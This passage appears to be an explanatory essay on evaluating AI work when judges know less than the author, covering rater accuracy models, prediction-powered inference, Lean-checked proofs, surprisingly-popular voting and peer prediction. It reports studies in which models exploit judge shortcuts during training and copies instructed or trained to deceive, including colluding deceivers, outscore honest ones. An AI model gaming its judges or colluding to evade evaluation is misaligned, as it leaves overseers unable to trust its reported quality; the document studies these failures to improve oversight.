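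Another option is to make the judge's errors harder for the author to rely on. Yang and colleagues left out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut earned credit every time. With about half the criteria missing, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% in science, up from 50.4% with the full rubric, and 30.1% in medicine, up from 28.2%. The science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

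## Corrections that use some trusted labels

A tester who has trusted labels for even a small part of the work can measure errors that all the judges share. Testing bodies have long done this by planting papers that experts scored in advance. Engelhard (1996), in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Performance Assessments*, built a statistical model for such papers. He used 373 essays from a field test of Georgia's high school graduation writing exam. Twenty judges and a panel of experts had scored the essays. Some judges were more accurate than others, and some essays were easier to score accurately.

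### Measuring judges against a panel

Engelhard's rater accuracy model has the same form as the many-facet Rasch model, but it predicts whether a judge's score will match the panel's:

log(P(match) / P(no match)) = judge's accuracy − difficulty of scoring the essay − difficulty of scoring the criterion

Engelhard, Wang and Wind fitted the model to the 20 judges and 100 seventh-grade essays in their 2018 study. Each judge scored every essay once for ideas and organisation and once for language. The most accurate judge matched the experts 70% of the time and the least accurate 55%. Together, the judges matched the experts on 72% of the language scores but only 54% of the scores for ideas.

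The essays differed more in difficulty than the judges did in accuracy. According to the model's estimates, the least accurate judge would match the experts' score for ideas about 85% of the time on the easiest essays, while the most accurate judge would match it only about 30% of the time on the hardest. The model estimates each essay's difficulty from only 40 scores, so these extremes are partly due to chance. But a testing body that looked only for inaccurate judges would miss the essays that nearly everyone finds hard to score.

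The panel's score defines accuracy here, so the panel has to be right about the work that the judges get wrong, though it doesn't have to be able to produce that work. Suppose a panel misjudges 20 out of 100 proofs. A judge who is right about all 100 gets an accuracy of 80%, and a judge who makes the same 20 mistakes as the panel gets 100%. In the 2018 study, the experts had also trained the judges, so they could have passed on their own mistakes. Three experts probably make few serious mistakes about the work of 12-year-olds, but we can't assume the same of a panel grading an author who knows more than its members do.

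Expert scores are also scarce. *Evaluating the Quality of Ratings in Writing Assessment* (2012), a thesis that Engelhard supervised, notes that testing bodies often can't measure accuracy directly during live scoring. A model of whether the judge's scores match the expert's leaves out whether the judge was too harsh or too kind, which a tester needs to know to correct an author's average.

### Estimating the judge's bias for one author

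Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted labels with many cheap judge scores. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Dorner and colleagues studied how much it helps with AI judges. The judge first scores a large number of the author's answers. The tester then picks some answers at random, gets trusted labels for them and calculates

estimate = average judge score + average of (trusted label − judge score) on the labelled answers

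The second term estimates and removes the judge's bias. Over many random samples, its average is the author's true average minus the judge's average, so adding the judge's average gives the true average.

Correcting scores with trusted labels works for any judge, including one who passes everything or prefers wrong answers. The earlier judge ranked two authors in reverse order, scoring A at 90 and B at 80. On average, the trusted labels would lower A's score by 10 points and raise B's by 10, restoring the true scores of 80 and 90. The correction doesn't require judges' errors to be independent or their discrimination to be positive.

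The method requires correct labels for a random sample of the same author's answers. A correction for author A would make author B's score worse, so each author needs its own labels, and needs new ones if training changes its behaviour. The method corrects only the average, so a valid proof that the judge rejects stays rejected if it has no trusted label.

### What the judge's scores add

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Suppose an author is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 87.8% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. For every 1,000 answers, this gives:

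| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The judge's verdicts are correct 85% of the time, but they give an estimate of 83% for the author's accuracy. With 200 trusted labels and no judge, the standard error of the estimate is 2.1 points. Adding unlimited judge scores and applying the formula above raises it to 2.7 points, because the judge's mistakes vary so much from answer to answer.

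A later version of the method avoids this by giving the judge's scores a weight, λ:

estimate = average trusted label + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. When judge scores far outnumber labels, the best weight is the covariance of label and judge score divided by the variance of the judge score. Here the best weight is 0.31.

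Suppose 91% of the labelled answers are right, and the judge accepted 86% of the labelled answers, compared with 83% of all answers. The random sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the tester lowers the estimate to 91 + 0.31 × (83 − 86), or about 90.1%.

Dorner and colleagues show that the judge's scores can multiply the value of the trusted labels by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's score and the truth. In the example, r² is about 0.15, so 200 labels are worth about 234. That takes an unlimited supply of judge scores, but 2,000 of them already make the labels worth 231. A correlation of 0.5 would make 200 labels worth 267, and one of 0.9 would make them worth about 1,050.

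They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same information. The proof covers right-or-wrong scores and labels that the tester assigns at random, but not methods that model how the judge's errors depend on the question.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. If an author is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of the answers, the judge's verdicts are correct 90.5% of the time and have no bias. But the correlation is zero, so the judge's scores don't help identify which answers are right. The tester still needs the trusted labels, because there is no way to know that the bias is zero without them.

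### Why a weaker judge at best halves the labels

Dorner and colleagues then show that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the author's answers are. Adding judge scores can therefore at most double the effective number of trusted labels, however many scores the tester collects.

A strong author makes few mistakes, and a judge who errs as often as the author rejects as many right answers as wrong ones. Suppose both are right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers in every 100, and also 10 right ones. Then r² is 0.44, and the labels are worth 1.8 times their number. If both are right 99% of the time, the labels are worth at most 1.98 times their number.

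The limit is much lower under the conditions that reverse a ranking, where the judge approves all of the author's mistakes. A set of trusted labels is then worth at most 1.125 times as many labels. For authors A and B, 200 labels would be worth 206.

Even a judge that reached the limit of two would leave the tester needing many labels. Suppose a tester wants to compare two authors who are each right about 90% of the time, using a separate random sample for each. The tester needs about 1,730 labels per author to bring the 95% margin of error on the difference down to 2 percentage points. The judge in the worked example reduces this to about 1,480, and a judge at the limit would reduce it to about 860.

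### Real judges and the exceptions

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used leading models' answers as the key for grading other models. The best possible multiplier was usually well below 2. It passed 2 only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test, they compared GPT-4's choices between answers with human experts' choices. The multiplier came close to 2 for some authors but never reached it.

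Judges do better if they give a probability instead of a verdict. When Llama 3.1 405B scored each MMLU answer with the probability it had assigned to that answer, the multiplier rose for every author. It slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate than the author. A judge who makes half as many mistakes as the author can make each trusted label worth up to four, and a judge who makes a tenth as many can make it worth up to 20. A judge can be this much more accurate than even a leading author if checking the work is much easier than doing it, or if developers have plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Giving judges correct reference answers might therefore save far more labelling than adding more judges without them.

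Dividing the questions by subject might also help, because a judge who is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. Dorner and colleagues tried this on MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiplier stayed below 2 in every subject. When those models judged GPT-4, the multiplier exceeded 2 in six subjects for one judge and in one subject for the other.

The same mathematics applies to human judges. If a majority of paid annotators is less accurate than the author, their votes can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half, even if the votes cost almost nothing.

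### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

A tester may be able to get more from a few labels by restricting how bad the judge can be. The share of answers that a judge rejects depends on three rates:

share rejected = f × c + (1 − f) × a

Here f is the author's failure rate, c is the share of wrong answers the judge catches, and a is the share of right answers the judge wrongly rejects. If the tester knows c and a, then

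f = (share rejected − a) / (c − a)

In the worked example, this gives (0.170 − 0.122) / (0.60 − 0.122), or 10%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* covers the usual case, where the tester doesn't know c and a exactly. Its method chooses the values of c, a and the author's failure rate that make the trusted labels and the judge's other scores most probable together, while keeping c and a within set limits. It still needs trusted labels to set those limits. With 200 labels in the worked example, the judge might reject 12 of 20 wrong answers and 22 of 180 right ones. The method's default limits would then be about 47% to 71% for c and 10% to 15% for a. Those limits and the share of answers rejected would only narrow the failure rate to between about 4% and 19%, so the labels also have to help estimate the failure rate itself.

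Limits that exclude the true rates bias the result. In a simple case the paper analyses, where the tester fixes c and a at single values, more data reduces the noise but not the bias. If the tester in the example sets a at 10% instead of 12.2% and has far more judge scores than labels, the estimated failure rate approaches 14%, and extra scores make this wrong estimate look more certain.

When failures are rare, an error in a does the most damage. In the example, a one-point error in a matters nine times as much as a one-point error in c. This is a problem with judges who know less than the author, since they may reject right answers whose methods they don't recognise.

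When labels are scarce, limits that miss the true rate can still be better than none, because they may reduce the error from noise by more than they add in bias. The default limits are 75% intervals, so each misses the true rate roughly a quarter of the time. In experiments, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of its rivals, a reduction similar to that from having 10% more labels. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%.

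These experiments provide little evidence about judges weaker than the author. In the main tests, a model with 8 billion parameters judged one with 0.5 billion, and a model with 70 billion judged one with 7 billion. A judge who knows less than the author may be confidently wrong, and then grouping by confidence would help less.

### Where trusted labels can come from

When no expert knows more than the author, the tester needs labels that don't depend on anyone's judgment of the whole work. These labels can come from four sources, each of which settles a different question.

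An experiment can show whether a predicted material conducts electricity or whether a program runs correctly. Nobody has to understand how the author reached the prediction, but a correct prediction doesn't prove that the author's explanation is right. Experiments are also expensive, so people tend to run them only on work that a judge has already approved. In the worked example, a tester who checked only the accepted answers would find that 95% were right and might conclude that the judge was excellent. But 110 of the 170 rejected answers were also right, and testing even a few of the rejected answers at random would reveal the problem.

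Later outcomes can provide labels for forecasts, business plans and advice. Carrell and West judged calculus professors by their students' grades in later courses, which the students couldn't have known when they rated the professors. But outcomes depend on luck and other people's actions, so assessing one author can take many outcomes. They also arrive late, so the labels may describe an AI system that its developer has since replaced.

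A tester can also plant errors in work known to be correct and count how many the judge catches. This requires less labeling than finding real mistakes. An author who is right 98% of the time makes about 100 mistakes in 5,000 answers, so finding 100 real mistakes takes thousands of labels, whereas the tester can write 100 false steps directly.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the author's own, because a person or model that knows less than the author may be unable to invent equally subtle mistakes. If the judge in the worked example caught 90% of planted errors but only 60% of real ones, the tester would estimate the author's failure rate at about 6% instead of 10%. Planted errors also don't show how often the judge rejects correct work because it is unfamiliar.

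### Proofs that a computer can check

The strongest trusted labels come from mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program can check every step. A human judge then only has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the original problem, and doesn't need to follow the proof, which may be far beyond them.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the largest test of this approach so far. The company published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean.

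OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By October 10, the company had repaired 14 other proofs, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

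Lean code can be correct and still prove something other than the paper's main result. The Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the Xena post, which found that about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a lesser result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a tester who counted each paper with code as fully checked would have mislabelled about 13% of them.

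People still had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this. In November, Xena reported that nobody had systematically applied its recommended tests for AI-written Lean code to the release. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a separate collection of AI-written Lean proofs, also warns that people still need to verify that its formal statements match the papers. Checking a statement is much easier than checking a long proof, but it still takes someone who understands the definitions.

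### Labels from checkable work

Suppose a tester wants to know what share of the papers without Lean code are correct, and uses the machine-checked papers to calibrate an AI judge that reads ordinary prose. The tester has confirmed the formal statements, so every machine-checked paper is correct. The judge accepts 95% of these papers, which suggests that it is 5 points too harsh. It accepts 90% of the papers without Lean code, so the tester adds 5 points and estimates that 95% of them are correct.

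The labelled papers contain no wrong ones, however, so the tester hasn't learned how the judge treats wrong papers. If it accepts half of them, only 89% of the unchecked papers are correct, because

0.89 × 95% + 0.11 × 50% ≈ 90%

The real number of wrong papers would then be more than twice the estimate. The formula for prediction-powered inference is still valid, but the tester has broken its main condition by using labels that aren't a random sample of the papers in question.

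Checked and unchecked papers can differ in several ways. A false theorem can't get a valid Lean proof, so wrong papers end up among the unchecked ones. Some subjects are also easier to write in Lean because other people have already formalised the definitions, and a judge that does well on those may do worse on a subject with few formal proofs. A paper may also be unchecked because its formal version wasn't ready in time. The Xena post suggests that OpenAI published before it had finished some of the formal versions.

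Engelhard found a small version of this problem in 1996. In one example from his Georgia data, the judges' accuracy ranking could change depending on which essays he used to test them, even though all the essays came from the same exam. A short algebraic proof and a new theory in geometry differ much more than those essays did, so the best judge of one may not be the best judge of the other.

Related papers also provide less evidence than the same number of independent papers. A single sign error invalidated three manuscripts, and the release has almost two manuscripts per problem. A tester should therefore sample groups of papers that depend on one another and count each group as one observation when calculating the margin of error.

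The direct remedy is to draw a random sample from all the work and determine whether each piece in it is correct, however difficult that is. For a mathematics paper, this might mean paying specialists for weeks of checking or commissioning a formal proof. The tester can sample more papers from hard subjects if the calculation gives each of them less weight. But no weighting can make up for papers that had no chance of getting a label. If 90 papers in a random sample of 200 are provably right and nobody can settle the other 110, the labels show only that between 45% and 100% of the sample is correct.

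## Methods that need no trusted labels

When nobody can settle whether a fair sample of the work is correct, a tester has to get more information from the judges and authors. Extra verdicts of the same kind won't help, because the tester can't use them to tell true quality from an error that every judge makes. The tester can instead ask judges to predict one another's verdicts, measure how well one author's answer predicts another's, or look for contradictions between verdicts, which prove that somebody is wrong.

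### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer in such cases. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will say yes. The tester then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

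Suppose 60% of people say yes. The yes voters expect 80% of people to say yes, and the no voters expect 67.5%. The average prediction is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5% = 75%

Yes gets 15 points less than people predicted and no gets 15 points more, so the tester picks no, although it lost the vote.

To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes given that it isn't. People know both figures but not which case is real, so they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so on average they overestimate it and underestimate the vote for no, the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove that ideal reasoners' average prediction is always below the actual vote for the right answer, unless everybody votes for it.

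Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. In this pair of examples from the same paper, ideal reasoners cast the same votes with the same confidence, but the right answers differ:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| People who say it is the capital | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
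| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

The method can work even when the majority is wrong, but only if an answer is more popular when it is right than when it is wrong, and people know roughly how popular it would be in each case. The second condition is hard to meet when the judges know less than the author.

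Suppose 20% of judges notice a gap in a proof and fail it, while the other 80% pass it and expect 95% of judges to do the same. If the judges who notice the gap expect 80% to pass the proof, the average predicted pass rate is 92%. The actual rate is 80%, so "fail" is more common than predicted and wins. But if they think the gap is obvious and expect only 10% to pass the proof, the average prediction is 78%, and "pass" wins. The informed minority therefore has to know that other judges commonly miss the gap, as well as noticing it themselves. If no judge notices the gap, everyone passes the proof, and "pass" can't be less common than predicted.

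### Tests with people and with AI models

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the answer that was more popular than predicted was usually the majority answer as well.

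The questions about whether a state's largest city was its capital suited the method particularly well, because anyone who knows the right answer can guess why others get it wrong.

The art test is better evidence that the method can correct a shared error. Art professionals judged whether works would sell for more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but the majority of the panel said yes only 10% of the time. Each professional leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule removed the bias by accepting a high price with about 25% of the votes. This worked because the professionals had some ability to recognise expensive art. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer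 that fits it best may be wrong.

The surprisingly popular rule has worked less well with language models. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, collected 125 votes per question from five open models and compared the rule with majority voting and three others. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer from one model. On questions about events after the models' training data ended, every rule performed at chance. The surprisingly popular rule needs voters who can predict one another's votes and a minority who know the right answer. The models could predict votes much better than they could identify right answers, so they met only the first requirement.

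On 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The exam's makers had kept only questions that leading models got wrong, so reversing the models' answers was likely to look good. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write in an appendix that the method made large gains on these questions, but the accuracies they report for individual models, 8% to 29%, contradict this.

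In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four language models judge 871 code-review items. The surprisingly popular rule and its relatives were about one point less accurate than a plain majority vote, but they reduced calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) by 21% to 32%.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the rule with 16 combinations of four models. The rule did worse than majority voting in all 16 on the multiple-choice test MMLU, but better in 15 of 16 on a set of preferences between chatbot answers. They inferred the models' predictions from how often the models' answers had coincided on other questions, rather than asking for them, so this is not a full test of the original method.

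Ai and colleagues also prove that if models err independently and do better than guessing, the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller lead, on average, than majority voting does. This happens because a model that answers correctly also raises the predicted vote for the right answer, which the rule subtracts. They designed alternatives that usually beat majority voting, but these did poorly on questions where at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17% of those questions, and the alternatives on 19% to 25%. The figures are low partly because the researchers selected questions with shared mistakes, but testers most need help with such questions.

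Plain agreement between models can still be good evidence when wrong answers rarely coincide. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) selected the answer on which models from different families agreed, and this method beat a single AI verifier on all seven benchmarks. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was the author, the method also beat DeepSeek's own most frequent answer by 20 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by 3.3 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that make different mistakes will seldom reach the same number. A verdict on whether a proof is correct can be wrong in only one way, so agreement on it is much weaker evidence.

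### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction checks authors' answers against one another. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports when nobody would learn the truth. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) notes that few versions give good incentives without assumptions about how people's information is related.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models. Several authors answer the same question, and a separate model, the predictor, estimates how likely one author was to write exactly the answer they did. It makes one estimate without seeing any other author's answer and another after seeing one. (Qiu and colleagues call this model the "expert", although it may be much weaker than the authors.) Alice's score for helping to predict Bob's answer is

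log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's from 20% to 40%, she earns log 2, or 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, she loses 0.69. The tester repeats this for every pair of authors and averages each author's scores. When the predictor is given Alice's answer, it is also given both authors' answers to three other questions, so it can learn how their answers are related. The estimate without Alice's answer uses only Bob's answers to other questions. Neither estimate requires judging whether Alice's or Bob's answer is right.

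Qiu and colleagues assume that all the authors and predictors start with the same beliefs about how the authors' answers are related. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, which means that an author who expects everyone else to be honest can't raise their expected score by changing their answers. When everyone is honest, the expected score is the mutual information between two authors' answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Replacing an answer according to some rule can't make it reveal more. No other equilibrium gives an author a higher expected score.

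But another equilibrium can give the same score. Suppose every author calls a proof valid when they believe it is invalid, and invalid when they believe it is valid. Their verdicts are as useful for predicting one another as before, so a predictor that has learned the reversal will give the same scores. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement rates also have a second solution, in which every verdict is reversed.

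Honesty in this theorem also means reporting what one believes, which may be false. If all the authors share a misconception, their answers predict one another well, so they all score well.

A second theorem allows authors and predictors to start with different beliefs. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if both groups are large and come from the same varied population. A larger group makes it harder to profit from a lie aimed at one predictor's beliefs but doesn't remove a misconception that the whole population shares.

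### A very small model as the predictor

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The predictor had only 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

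That is an impressive result for such a small model, but three of the four authors who supplied the answers were honest. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had trained to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can help restore abilities a model already had, but not that it can make a strong author more accurate.

Another experiment tested whether scores could expose deception. The researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. Ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive authors were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the authors were more than 100 times the predictor's size, and it tended to work better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor can't solve the question itself, so it relies more on the answer it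 is given. A misleading answer would then make the prediction worse and receive a lower score.

Model size is only a rough measure of ability, and the trend isn't smooth. When the authors were copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 77% of questions with a predictor of 1.5 billion parameters, but on only 44% with one of 3 billion.

In most cases, the models had also been instructed to deceive, which might make the deception easier to detect. Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing a model from Wen and colleagues' study that had become misleading without such instructions, and they found a similar trend.

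Detecting dishonesty is different from detecting mistakes. Qiu and colleagues also measured how well scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, using authors with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
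| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for useful scores. The change of sign is more worrying, because correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones with the largest predictor, so a tester who picked it would have rewarded mistakes. Results also varied by subject, with a correlation between average score and average accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

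Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several predictors on a few tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but the tester then needs some trusted labels. It also assumes that the best predictor on those tasks will work on the ones nobody can check.

### Deceivers in the majority and predictable mistakes

The equilibrium result covers an author who deceives alone. Authors who deceive together can make their answers predict one another. Qiu and colleagues leave the general problem of collusion open, but they tested pools of four authors with different numbers of deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive authors scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the pool. A 0.36-billion-parameter predictor did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four authors were deceptive.

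Models can make predictable mistakes without colluding. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. One model's choice therefore gives some information about another's, and a good enough predictor would reward that information even though it is unrelated to truth.

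Suppose three authors give the same wrong answer to a question and a fourth gives the right one. The predictor assigns any author a 60% chance of giving the wrong answer. This rises to 80% given another author's wrong answer, or falls to 30% given the right answer instead. The three wrong authors score about −0.04 on average, and the right one scores −0.69. If the tester trains authors on these scores, the training will favor the shared mistake on this question.

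In reply to this kind of example, Qiu and colleagues argue that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer could help a predictor anticipate the common mistake. But the predictor has to work out the mistake from the correct answer, and a very weak model may not be able to do that for an advanced proof.

### What disagreement proves

Consistency checks need much weaker assumptions, but they also prove less. If one judge passes a proof and another fails it, one of them is wrong. Suppose two judges disagree on 30 out of 100 proofs. They made 30 errors between them on those proofs, and on each of the other 70 they could both be right or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. This calculation assumes only that each proof is either valid or invalid. It doesn't require the judges to be competent or their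 errors to be independent.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an alarm. The tester sets a minimum accuracy and checks whether any possible set of right answers would let all the judges meet it. If none would, at least one judge is below the minimum.

The paper's example uses 25 comparisons between two chatbot answers, A and B. GPT-4 and a panel of people gave these verdicts:

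| Verdict | GPT-4 | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 5 | 4 |
| B is better | 10 | 18 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 |

Suppose the tester wants each judge to recognise more than two thirds of the cases where A is better, more than two thirds where B is better, and more than two thirds of the ties. The panel chose A only four times and called only three ties, so it can meet this standard only if A is better in at most five comparisons and at most four are ties. GPT-4 chose B ten times, so it can meet the standard only if B is better in at most 14. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 comparisons, so at least one judge must miss the standard whatever the right answers are.

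Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the alarm goes off even if the standard is only more than half, but this appears to be a mistake. A could be better in 6 of the 25 comparisons and B in 14, with 5 ties. GPT-4 could then have recognised 5 of the A wins, 10 of the B wins and all 5 ties, and the panel 4, 14 and 3, so both would pass. The alarm at two thirds is sound, and it would have been right here, because GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of human experts in 14 comparisons and the panel in 15, both below two thirds.

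The alarm doesn't show which judge is at fault. It also doesn't go off when judges agree on wrong answers, as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges. Adding a suggested answer key doesn't solve this, because without independent evidence that the key is right, it must be treated like another judge's answers, which might be wrong.

Contradictions in the work sometimes reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose a tester gives judges one proof that a statement is true and another that it is false. If every judge accepts both, every judge has made at least one mistake, but the tester still doesn't know which proof is flawed. A judge can also pass this test by rejecting both proofs or by accepting only a flawed one.

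### Screening judges before experts see them

Simple checks can still save experts' time by removing judges that are plainly unsuitable. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a six-stage process in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* and try it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small language models as coaches, each on three amounts of data, and had five AI judges score the results on seven measures. Three judges could run on the institution's own computers, and two were commercial models.

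DeShong and colleagues first decide what a judge can reasonably score, and use code to check whatever it can. They then look for missing scores, scores outside the scale, and judges that give everything the same score. Next, they compare each local judge with the commercial ones, test whether judges favor models from their own family, and check whether the choice of coach depends on the judge. They have not yet carried out the last stage, in which dental hygiene experts would grade the answers without seeing the AI scores.

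The checks found that some answers from one coach, based on Qwen3, had been cut off, which may have lowered its scores. The other coach led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the lead was too uncertain to meet the researchers' standard for choosing it.

Two of the three local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of the seven measures. A local judge passes a measure if its agreement with the commercial judges is not detectably different from the commercial judges' agreement with each other. This requirement is weak when the sample is small, because a large difference can go undetected. DeShong and colleagues warn that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the judges are equivalent. They also say that these checks don't validate accuracy, since AI judges can agree and share a bias.

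The comparison could also underrate a judge that is better than the commercial ones. In the trial, one commercial judge flagged invented facts in answers where no other judge found any. Those flags may have been false alarms, or that judge may have been the only one to detect real errors. Someone who knows dental hygiene would have to decide which.
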